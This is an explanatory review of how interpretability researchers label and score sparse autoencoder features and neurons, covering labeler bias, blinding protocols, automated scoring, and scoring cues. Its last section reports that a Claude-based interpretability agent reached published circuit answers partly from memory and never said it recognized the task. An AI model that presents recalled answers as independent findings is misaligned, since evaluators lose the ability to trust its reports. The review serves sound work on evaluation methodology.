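Thirteen of these labels, covering 307 features, concern grammatical number (singular or plural). The way the labelers selected the features explains much of this pattern, though they may also have been thinking about number.

Marks and colleagues were studying subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each pair they measured how strongly the model preferred one verb form to the other. They then estimated how much that preference would change if a feature had its activation from the other sentence:

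effect ≈ slope × (activation in the other sentence − activation in this one)

The slope is the change in the preference per unit of the feature's activation. The circuit includes a feature if its average effect was large enough. If a feature is equally active in both sentences, the difference in brackets is zero, and so is the effect. Every feature in an agreement circuit must therefore respond in some way to whether the subject is singular or plural.

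The circuits for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. These counts include SAE reconstruction errors and count a feature once for each word position where it matters. Marks and colleagues also examined classifiers that guess a person's profession from a biography. They had trained these only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier circuits contained 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma, and these features are probably the source of the labels "she" and "he". According to the *Sparse Feature Circuits* code repository, the labels are mainly used for drawing circuit diagrams. The 722 features are therefore very unlikely to be a random sample, which would presumably contain far fewer detectors of plural nouns.

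This weakens McCann's broader argument that any labeling process with short descriptions will produce repeated labels. It also means the researchers' prior knowledge was partly sound. Someone who knows how a feature entered an agreement circuit has good reason to think, before examining it, that it probably responds to grammatical number.

But the selection doesn't guarantee that a feature responds mainly to grammatical number. Some features in these circuits detect the start or end of a clause and help carry information about the subject across it. Marks and colleagues labeled these as boundary detectors, so they did not label every feature as singular or plural.

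### Short labels

The labels average three words, and 73% have three words or fewer. McCann measures how much identity such short labels leave open. If N is the number of features and n the number that share a given label, the remaining uncertainty is the sum, over all labels, of

(n / N) × log₂ n

In these data, reading a label leaves an average of 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it describes, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or about 0.93 bits, nearly a third of the total. The count of 235 labels may overstate their variety, because it treats "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three different labels.

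Some repetition is harmless because each layer has its own SAE, and if a network carries the same information through several layers, each SAE may have a feature for it. But McCann's table places the 101 "plural nouns" features at 18 combinations of layer and component, so one feature in each place would account for only 18 of them.

Notes on some of the features suggest what the short labels leave out. Various "plural nouns" features have notes such as "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their larger dictionaries, where over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. Labeling all of them "the" would be correct but wouldn't distinguish them.

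McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. A scorer would see one text that activates only the labeled feature and another that activates only a similar feature, and would judge which fits the label better. If "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, the scorer can only guess. McCann has not yet run this test. A simpler proposal is to divide a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. That seems too harsh, since it would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even where the label is true and the repetition is harmless.

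### Topics for outsiders, grammar for insiders

Knowing the task may also have influenced the researchers' vocabulary. The best evidence comes from raters outside the project. Marks and colleagues recruited them for the first version of the paper, in 2024, from the Slack channel of ARENA, a group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each Pythia feature or neuron, the raters saw its top tokens, the output tokens it affected most and passages marked with its activations. They described the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

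| Origin of the units | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Agreement task | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Biography classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The biography features may have scored high because many of them detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to recognize.

The descriptions were more revealing than the scores. Marks and colleagues report a common error in which raters named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns". The researchers' example of the correct answer is also the label they used most themselves.

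This is one of the few cases where people with different knowledge described the same kind of material. It suggests that knowing the task changes what a labeler notices, but it doesn't establish who was right. The researchers' knowledge gave them a reason to favor a grammatical label for a feature from the agreement circuit, but not for a randomly selected feature. A contrast test could settle individual cases, because a politics feature should be active on a sentence about one senator and a plural-noun feature on a recipe for onions.

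The comparison is also informal. Marks and colleagues describe the pattern but did not count how often it occurred. Besides knowing the task, the researchers had worked with these features for longer and had been thinking about syntax. Marks and colleagues suspect the study's design and suggest trying other instructions. In the 2025 version, they add that labels may vary with the annotator and the task of interest.

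### Little sign of motivated labeling

Motivated labeling is possible, because the researchers stood to gain from tidy labels. In their account of subject-verb agreement, detectors of noun number pass information to features that promote matching verbs, and a diagram full of labels like "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verbs" supports that account. But an honest labeler with little space would write the same words.

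The notes are evidence against a motive to oversell the labels, since someone with that motive would be unlikely to publish doubts about them. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have wording that qualifies the label, such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". One remark reads "mainly in PPs [prepositional phrases], object position. not sure if spurious". The evidence is limited, though, because about 90% of the features have no note, and a word such as "includes", which McCann also counts as hedging, may only add detail.

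The biography classifiers provide a better check because the researchers could measure the effects of their judgments. They judged whether each feature in the circuit was relevant to profession and switched off those they judged irrelevant. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the results for Pythia, where they switched off 55 of 67 features.

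| Features removed | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 random SAE features | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| 55 chosen by the researchers | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 chosen using data with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |

If the classifier ignores gender, its accuracy on gender should be near 50%. The researchers' choices of features worked as well as choices based on data they had not used, so their reading of the features was informative regardless of what they hoped to find. A stricter control would have removed 55 random features from the circuit itself. On average, that set would share about 45 features with the researchers' set, so removing it might have much of the same effect.

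Marks and colleagues had built the training set so that gender was the unwanted signal, and they knew what to look for when they judged the features. Their success doesn't show how a labeler who lacked that knowledge would have done, although they present the method as one that works even when nobody knows the unwanted signal beforehand.

### A blinded rater for features and neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues used a blinded rater to test whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. The rater was Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, who had written the scoring rubric with a colleague, Nick Turner. Blinding presumably means that Jermyn did not know whether each unit was a feature or a neuron.

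To avoid judging units only by their top-activating examples, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. For each unit, Jermyn formed an interpretation from the examples and the output tokens the unit made more likely, then awarded points.

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
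| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the strongly activating tokens | 0–5 |
| Fit with the output tokens | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 instead of 15 because a perfect score for the output tokens makes the next item irrelevant. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

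A rater who saw patterns everywhere would have found some in the neurons too, so their median score of 0 suggests that Jermyn did not label things too readily. This supports the comparison between features and neurons more than it supports the absolute scores. If Jermyn's familiarity with the project or the text added a couple of points to every unit's score, the gap would stay the same, but the features' score of 12 would be too high.

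The rubric allows such inflation. It awards up to six points for the rater's confidence and the interpretation's specificity, and a wrong interpretation can earn those points too. Jermyn also judged the fit on the same material that had suggested the interpretation.

The blinding may also not have worked well. The gap between 0 and 12 suggests that features and neurons looked very different, and someone who had spent months on the project could probably tell them apart. Researchers can check this by asking the rater to guess each unit's type before revealing it. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding was not effective.

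### Sorting images without seeing the activations

In an earlier study, a researcher judged the inputs instead of the units. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle. For one of these neurons, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The team had drawn the images at random from every level of activation. The categories were:

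- a curve at an angle similar to the neuron's preferred one
- an imperfect curve, for instance one that was too flat
- a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle
- no curve

Cammarata's categories matched the activations well, with clear curves among the strongest activations and curves at the wrong angle among the most negative. Hiding the activations matters most for ambiguous images, because a person who knows that an image strongly activates a supposed curve detector will look harder for a curve in it. Cammarata could not see the activations and so did not know which label would support the hypothesis.

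However, he knew the hypothesis, and it had determined the categories. The team defined a "curve" by its resemblance to the neuron's feature visualization, a synthetic image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Every category concerned curves, so the exercise could not have revealed that the neuron responded to something else. The neuron might have been detecting clocks, for example, since many of its top-activating images showed them. The team addressed this possibility in other ways, including by testing the neuron on drawings of plain curves. Some of these drawings activated it up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ordinary images, and a clock detector would be unlikely to respond so strongly to plain curves.

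Many images that activated the neuron were in neither the "curve" nor the "imperfect curve" category. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The researchers also examined what had driven the neuron in the unexplained cases and found subtle curves in many of the images. They concluded that the remainder was consistent with labeling errors or misfires, and suggested that the neuron might detect curves better than people do.

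That may be right, but it again allows confirmation bias, because by this stage the researchers knew which images had contradicted the hypothesis and were looking for curves in them. Their visualizations are also imperfect evidence. They show what the previous layer contributed, and that layer has its own curve detectors, so a curve in the visualization explains why the neuron was active without proving that the image contains one. A second blind sorting, with both matching and contradictory images, would have been a fairer test.

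### Predicting activations instead of naming them

Both of these studies relied on the judgment of one author. Another approach is to ask many people to predict what a unit will do, so that each answer can be scored objectively. An appealing but false explanation of the unit then improves a person's score only if it leads to correct predictions.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly activated one part of an image network, then tested how well they could predict its response to other images. Some participants saw synthetic feature visualizations, and others saw natural photographs. Those who saw synthetic images were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw natural images were more accurate, faster and more confident.

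Accuracy above 50% is easier to interpret with a simple model. Suppose that people know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

If participants either know the answer or guess between two options, an accuracy of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer 64% of the time. When Borowski and colleagues provided a single synthetic example instead of the full set, accuracy fell to 65%, which corresponds to knowing the answer 30% of the time, less than half as often.

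The advantage of natural images held for both experts and lay participants, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen units, so it was not limited to units that make good illustrations. But this comparison between two kinds of image doesn't show that experts and lay people predicted equally well. Expertise in neural networks is also different from familiarity with the data, since almost everyone knows what ordinary photographs look like. A better test of familiarity would compare people who know specialist material, such as medical scans or legal text, with people who don't.

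*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes existing crowdsourced evaluations as noisy and costly, and notes that they typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations. It proposes a statistical method for combining unreliable ratings and a way to choose more informative inputs, which cut the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13.

### A blind labeling protocol

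These studies suggest a way to label features that reduces the influence of labelers' expectations. Suppose a team wants to label 100 features from an agreement circuit.

1. A colleague who will not label anything replaces the feature numbers with codes and removes every sign of the source, including published labels. A rater who can't tell which features belong to the circuit can't favor labels that suit it.
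2. The colleague adds 100 features drawn at random from the same SAEs, and perhaps some from a random network as decoys. These reveal how readily the raters see patterns, or apply a favorite label, when there is no special reason to.
3. Each rater gets the features in a different random order. After 20 plural-noun features, the next one may look like another. Cammarata's difficulties were partly of this kind, because looking at hundreds of curves left afterimages that made faint ones hard to judge.
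4. Several raters work alone, so that one person's habits do not decide the labels.
5. The team measures how well the raters agree before they discuss anything.
6. The team stores the final labels and only then reveals the sources. It marks any later change as a change, and checks cases that support its hypothesis as carefully as those that don't.

If raters label 60 circuit features and 15 random ones as detecting grammatical number, the 15 are not necessarily mistakes, because some random features do detect plurals. The team can test all 75 labels on new text. Failed labels among the random features suggest that raters tend to see number where it is absent.

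Agreement needs a correction for chance. In the data that McCann analyzed, about 43% of features had one of the common number labels. If two raters each used such labels for 43% of features but distributed them at random, they would still agree on whether a feature was about number 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

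Observed agreement of 80% would give a kappa of about 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right. Raters with the same background may agree because they share a mistaken expectation. Choosing raters with different backgrounds makes this less likely.

None of these steps removes a rater's familiarity with the corpus. Blinding can hide facts about a particular item, such as its source or its activation, but raters still have their general knowledge. Anyone who knows court opinions will recognize one from its first line, whatever code the colleague has assigned to the feature. The BERT annotators were blind to the ranking but not to the corpus, and Jermyn could not forget what earlier features had looked like.

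The only way to vary that knowledge is to use different raters, but newcomers such as the ARENA raters may miss grammatical patterns that the researchers were right to see. One solution is to have experts propose labels and newcomers use them to predict activations on new text. An expert's label is then kept if it helps newcomers predict accurately.

A small change to the protocol would directly measure the effect of knowing the task. The team could tell a random half of the raters that some of the features come from a circuit for subject-verb agreement, and tell the others nothing. None of the studies above included such a comparison. The hint is useful if it leads to labels that predict new activations better, but it is a source of bias if it mainly leads raters to give the random features labels about grammatical number that then fail on new text. Both effects could occur at once, and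 comparing their sizes would show whether the hint helps overall.

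## Automated labels and scores that ignore them

People can label a few hundred features blind, but a large SAE has millions, so language models now write most feature labels and other language models score them. A labeling model has no incentive to confirm the researcher's hypothesis and usually isn't given it, so motivated labeling of a single feature is much less likely. But the labels also depend on the patterns the model learned in its own training, and a researcher still chooses the text it is given.

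### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of the older language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each label from passages that showed the neuron's activation at each token. A scorer then received only the label and some passages, and predicted the activation at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

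About 0.6% of the labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones but improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used the resulting activations to revise its labels.

Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features. Each feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages, so they argued that a label should mainly help a scorer tell active passages from inactive ones. Their labeler, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. They introduced several new scores, including two that many later studies use:

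- In detection, the scorer reads the label and some unmarked passages, and decides which of them activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Both cost less than a fifth as much as simulation. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the items, and 1 means the same order.)

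### One feature scored by hand

In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the SAE pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Four invented sentences show how these mistakes affect the scores.

| Sentence | Feature active? | Broad label predicts | Narrow label predicts |
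|---|---|---|---|
| They won't stop talking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Please don't stop now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bus stop was empty | No | Yes | No |
| She bought two lemons | No | No | No |

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected) / 2

In detection, the broad label gets both active sentences right but only one of the two inactive ones, so it scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The narrow label makes the opposite mistake and also scores 0.75. In fuzzing, if the marks are on "stop" in the first two sentences, "was" in the third and "two" in the fourth, the broad label scores 1 because the mark in the third sentence is not on "stop". The narrow label still scores 0.75. In simulation, if each word is one token and the feature is equally active in the first two sentences, the correlation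 is 0.79 for the broad label and 0.68 for the narrow one.

The bus stop sentence is a lucky draw, because a random sentence would rarely contain "stop". The next table shows the results with "Rain fell all night" in its place.

| Score | Broad label, with the bus stop | Broad label, with the rain | Narrow label, with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
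| Fuzzing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With ordinary inactive text, the broad label gets a perfect score on all three tests, even though it is wrong.

### Wrong labels with high scores

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 300 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each label. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

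On average, a neuron was active in only 64% of the cases that fitted its label (the label's precision), and the label fitted only 50% of the cases in which the neuron was active (its recall). The neuron labeled "days of the week", for instance, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The labels still did far better than labels paired with random neurons, which scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall. But within this high-scoring group, the simulation score was almost uncorrelated with the labels' accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

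Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that is active on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five top-activating passages and five random ones. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that the random passages include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score even though it is wrong for half of what it covers.

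Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their labels suggested. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have when the prompt says 2000 should change the answer to "2001". On most such tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, while neurons chosen by measuring which tokens activated them had far more. This is a demanding test of GPT-4's labels, because they describe the text that activates a neuron, and OpenAI had said that they do not cover its effects on the output. The precision and recall results are a more serious problem because they concern what the labels were supposed to describe.

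### A rule that counts marks

The scorers in that study had to read the labels, which were inaccurate. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well a scorer could do without reading the label. The main experiment used fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels and scores.

Each test had 25 short passages, 20 in which the feature was active and five in which it was not. A program marked tokens in each passage, using a different rule for each group. In an active passage, it marked the tokens whose activation was at least 30% of the passage's highest. In an inactive passage, it marked n tokens, where n was the average number of tokens with any activation per active passage, rounded up.

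Suppose the activations in every active passage are 10, 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. The program marks one token in each of these passages, because only the 10 reaches the threshold of 3. But three tokens are active, so n = 3 and the program marks three tokens in every inactive passage. Answering "no" whenever a passage has three marks, and "yes" otherwise, gets all 25 passages right without using the label or the words.

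Real features are less tidy, but inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. For 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had taken the same tests by reading the label and the text. The stored tests no longer included the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks by rerunning the website's scoring code. The code also reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 tests, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks match the originals.

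The comparison is not quite fair to the language models, because the rule uses n, which the program computes from activations that the scorers never see. Chen therefore tried a rule that uses only the marks. It answers "yes" to every passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test. This rule scored 0.905, but Chen had thought of it after seeing the data, so Chen fixed the rule and preregistered a test on 500 other features of the same SAE. In that test it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On Gemma 2 2B, where only 27 tests were available, the result was inconclusive.

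When Chen gave inactive passages the same numbers of marks as active ones, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so the model had evidently not been relying on the number of marks. Even so, a score of 0.838 is not good evidence for a label on its own, because a rule that ignores labels can score 0.969 on the same test.

Other tests have similar cues. In the data that Bills and colleagues released, each neuron's five top-activating passages come first in the file. Someone who predicted activation throughout those five and none elsewhere would get a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so again the comparison shows only the score possible without the label.

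### Natural text and the effect on rankings

Chen also built a test without the position and mark cues. For 49 features, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added random passages. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its guesses had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when given the real label, and 0.013 when given another feature's label. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So labels do carry information about features, and a scorer can use it.

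A correlation of 0.331 is lower than the 0.478 that Jev got on Neuronpedia's passages, which are only 17 tokens long. In a further experiment, the gap varied with the length of the passage and not with the position of the strongest activation, so the cue doesn't explain it.

Researchers often use scores only to compare features or SAEs, and a cue that raises every score equally would not change the rankings. Chen also preregistered a test of whether the cue distorts rankings. Jev's scores on the website's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on natural text and 0.51 with the scores of a rule that always guesses the middle token. Because the first correlation was higher, the test did not show that the cue had distorted the ranking. Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong, but the test was too small to establish that they are right. When Chen planted a cue in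 the data, the scores rose but the ranking barely changed, so it is unknown whether the test could detect a real distortion.

### How corpus and sampling change the scores

There is better evidence that rankings are unstable for other reasons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time and checked whether each feature kept its score. They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation:

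reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score across settings, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score under one setting barely predicts its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. These are the results for an SAE on the small model Pythia 160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
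|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The passages affected scores much more than the wording of the label did, except in fuzzing, where no effect was reliable. Most of this was not visible in the average scores. Across the four corpora, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while scores for individual features rose and fell.

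Reliability across corpora can be low for good reason. A feature for computer code, for example, should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But The Pile and C4 are both general web text, so this doesn't explain why the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than expected by chance.

These results come from one layer in each of two models, with 100 to 267 features per condition and a single scorer. They still give reason for caution about picking the "most interpretable" features for closer study, since another random draw might have picked different ones. Motivated selection is also possible, because a researcher who doesn't like the first draw can take another, and readers won't know unless the paper reports how many there were. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the number of draws, the corpus, the labeling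 model and at least one measure of stability.

Their method could not have found the counting cue. Chen points out that a cue present under every setting adds no variation, so a score can be perfectly stable and still provide little information about the label.

### Testing a label on the corpus that suggested it

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of the problem seen with BERT, where a label holds in one corpus but not in others. Suppose that a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and that every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello". The labeler will probably write "the name Tom". A scorer who tests this label on the same corpus will find that it fits every time.

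More testing won't help. If q is the share of passages in which the label and the feature disagree, the chance of finding at least one disagreement in m random passages is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

When q is zero, this probability is zero for any m. The gap in the corpus that caused the wrong label also means the corpus has no passages that would expose the mistake. In another corpus, where 1% of passages mention Tom without a greeting, a random sample of 300 passages would expose it about 95% of the time.

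A test's value therefore depends on how much its text differs from the text that suggested the label. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a feature's top-activating passages, then writes a description and scores it in the same response. Any description that fits those passages is rewarded, even if it fits by luck. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) protects against lucky fits by using separate sets of articles for labeling and testing, but catching a gap like the missing Toms requires a different kind of text.

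Labels based only on top-activating passages do worse on weaker activations, but Paulo and colleagues note that a test that used only the strongest activations would not show this.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys studies that took their passages from varied sources, including web text, chat logs, biographies and physics papers. One study did not specify its source. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high simulation score may reflect the scorer's skill at finding patterns more than the quality of the label. If the scorer shares the labeler's habits, it may even guess correctly from a label that would mislead a person.

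### Checks that a wrong label can fail

No single check catches all of these errors.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the same corpus | A label that fitted by luck | A gap in the corpus |
| A different corpus | A label that holds only in the first corpus | A gap that both corpora share |
| Near-miss counterexamples | A label that is too broad | A label that is too narrow |
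| Shuffled labels | A score that does not depend on the label | A label that is only partly right |
| The best label-free rule | A cue in the construction of the test | A cue that nobody has thought of |

Near misses are passages that don't activate a feature but resemble ones that do, such as the bus stop passage. Researchers can find them automatically by looking for passages that activate a similar feature, as EleutherAI suggested in 2024 and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* now does. McCann's proposed test goes further by using specific similar features, one at a time.

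Another way to expose an overly broad label is to ask a language model to write sentences that fit it and see whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of labels failed this test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Sentences written from that label did not activate the feature, which detected the word "Hates" in film titles. The grammatical label is a natural guess for anyone who knows some linguistics, and it covers the true examples, so only new sentences could refute it. The test can still miss a broad label. If a feature responds only to "don't stop" but is labeled "stop", the model might happen to write only sentences containing "don't stop", and the label would pass.

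Shuffling gives each feature another feature's label. If the score hardly falls, it wasn't measuring how well the labels fit. The fall also depends on how varied the labels are. In McCann's collection, a random swap would give a "plural nouns" feature the same label again about 14% of the time. Even a poor label can score higher than a shuffled one. For example, "the word 'stop'" is a much better guide to the "don't stop" feature than "court judgments" would be.

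Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if it is higher than the score of the best label-free rule on the same passages and falls to that rule's score or below when the labels are shuffled. The fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia do not meet the first condition.

Researchers can also test features without using labels at all. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which a scorer tries to pick out the passage that does not belong with the others. This measures whether a feature's examples have something in common, but not whether a particular label describes the feature correctly.

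### Whether automation reduces the bias or moves it

There is a good case that automation reduces bias. An automated labeler doesn't get tired or carry ideas over from one feature to the next, and it has no result to defend. It can label every feature, so researchers don't have to show only the ones they understand. Its labels also seem to be about as good as a person's. In EleutherAI's comparison, they scored about the same as labels one researcher wrote for 35 features. Most importantly, researchers can repeat the whole process with one thing changed, as van der Ben and colleagues did, which is impossible with a person who has already seen the answer.

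Automation may only move the bias, because people still select the corpus, the passages, the score and the instructions. Paulo and colleagues, for example, instructed their labeler to look for patterns in the text and told it that it needn't mention uninformative examples. That is sensible advice for writing a short label, but it may also encourage the labeler to ignore passages that don't fit. A poorly worded prompt can also affect far more labels than one person's odd habit, because the same prompt can be used to write a million of them.

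The labeler's own biases also affect the labels. The "Hates" feature got a grammatical label that nobody had asked for, and language models produce plausible labels even for features of random networks. Testing the labels with a second model helps only if the two models have different biases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has Qwen and Mistral models test each other's labels, which is better than having one model test its own. But both were trained on large amounts of human writing, probably including much of the same text.

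Later work can also treat automated labels as the correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features and had a judge compare their descriptions with existing automated labels. When people checked 100 descriptions that had received a score of zero, they attributed only 27.7% of the failures to errors by the new model. In other cases the judge had made a mistake or the original label was wrong or ambiguous, and some of the new descriptions were better than the original labels.

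The most direct evidence about familiarity comes from people who read automated labels. *DECODE* (2026) had experts examine features together with groups of similar automated labels. One expert read the label "missing" before looking at the passages, then searched them for that idea. Another looked at the passages first, found no clear concept and took a candidate, "careful examination of records", from the labels. Both experts ended up looking for what a label suggested, but they found too many passages that didn't fit and marked the labels as needing revision.

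These two examples are not a controlled comparison, but they fit the rest of the evidence. Automation keeps the researcher's hopes out of the individual label, but much of the bias remains in the choice of text, prompt and test. This is an improvement if researchers vary those choices, because a prompt or a corpus is much easier to change than a person's memory. It could make matters worse if they treat the score as an independent check without asking how high someone could score while ignoring the label.

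## AI agents that already know the published answer

An agent that investigates a famous circuit may have been trained on many papers and tutorials explaining it, whereas a language model that labels an ordinary SAE feature has probably never seen an explanation of that feature. Researchers often test such agents by checking whether they reach the published conclusions, so an agent that has memorized the paper can do well even if it learns nothing from its experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in their own agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

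### An agent that explains circuits

The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, was given six circuits that human researchers had already found and explained. It had to describe what each component does. Most of the components are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

| Task | What the network has to supply | Network | Components | Published groups |
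|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The name of the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia 160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 layers of neurons | 2 |
| Acronyms | The last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored objects | The color of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
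| Entity tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent studied one component at a time, starting with 20 prompts and some initial results. It could use the logit lens to see which next tokens a component's output favors, look up which earlier tokens a head attends to most, and copy a component's activation from one prompt into another (activation patching), as Nanda did between Othello games. In each round it interpreted the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments, often with prompts of its own. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components based on the agent's descriptions, without further experiments.

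Another model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published ones. By this measure, the agent often but not consistently agreed with the human experts. A one-shot system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and wrote its description in a single pass, did about as well. The agent's extra experiments brought no clear gain in score, but the score measured only the final answer, and some of the experiments were sensible. For instance, the agent tested whether a head responded only to acts of giving by writing sentences with other verbs and replacing the people with companies.

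Guessing can also raise such a score. The published analysis of the greater-than circuit divides its 12 components into two groups. The eight heads find the start year, and the four layers of neurons make later years more likely. An agent that knew only that heads usually move information and neurons usually process it could sort all 12 correctly without running an experiment.

### What Claude could recite

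Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the name of the indirect object identification circuit and one example sentence, and asked what it knew about the circuit without tools or web access. Claude named the original paper, the groups of attention heads and the individual heads in GPT-2 small. For five of the six published groups, which contain 16 of the 18 heads, it listed every head and added only two that did not belong. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled part of the circuit.

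The agent's reports did not make this obvious, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task and most of its descriptions used different words from the paper. For example, the paper calls head 9 in layer 9 a "name mover", while the agent called it a "human recipient identification" mechanism, though a one-shot description of the same head did use the paper's term. The researchers were most surprised that neither system reproduced the published answer perfectly, even though Claude could recite it. An imperfect score looks like independent work, and Haklay and colleagues warn that memorization is easy to overlook unless researchers test for it.

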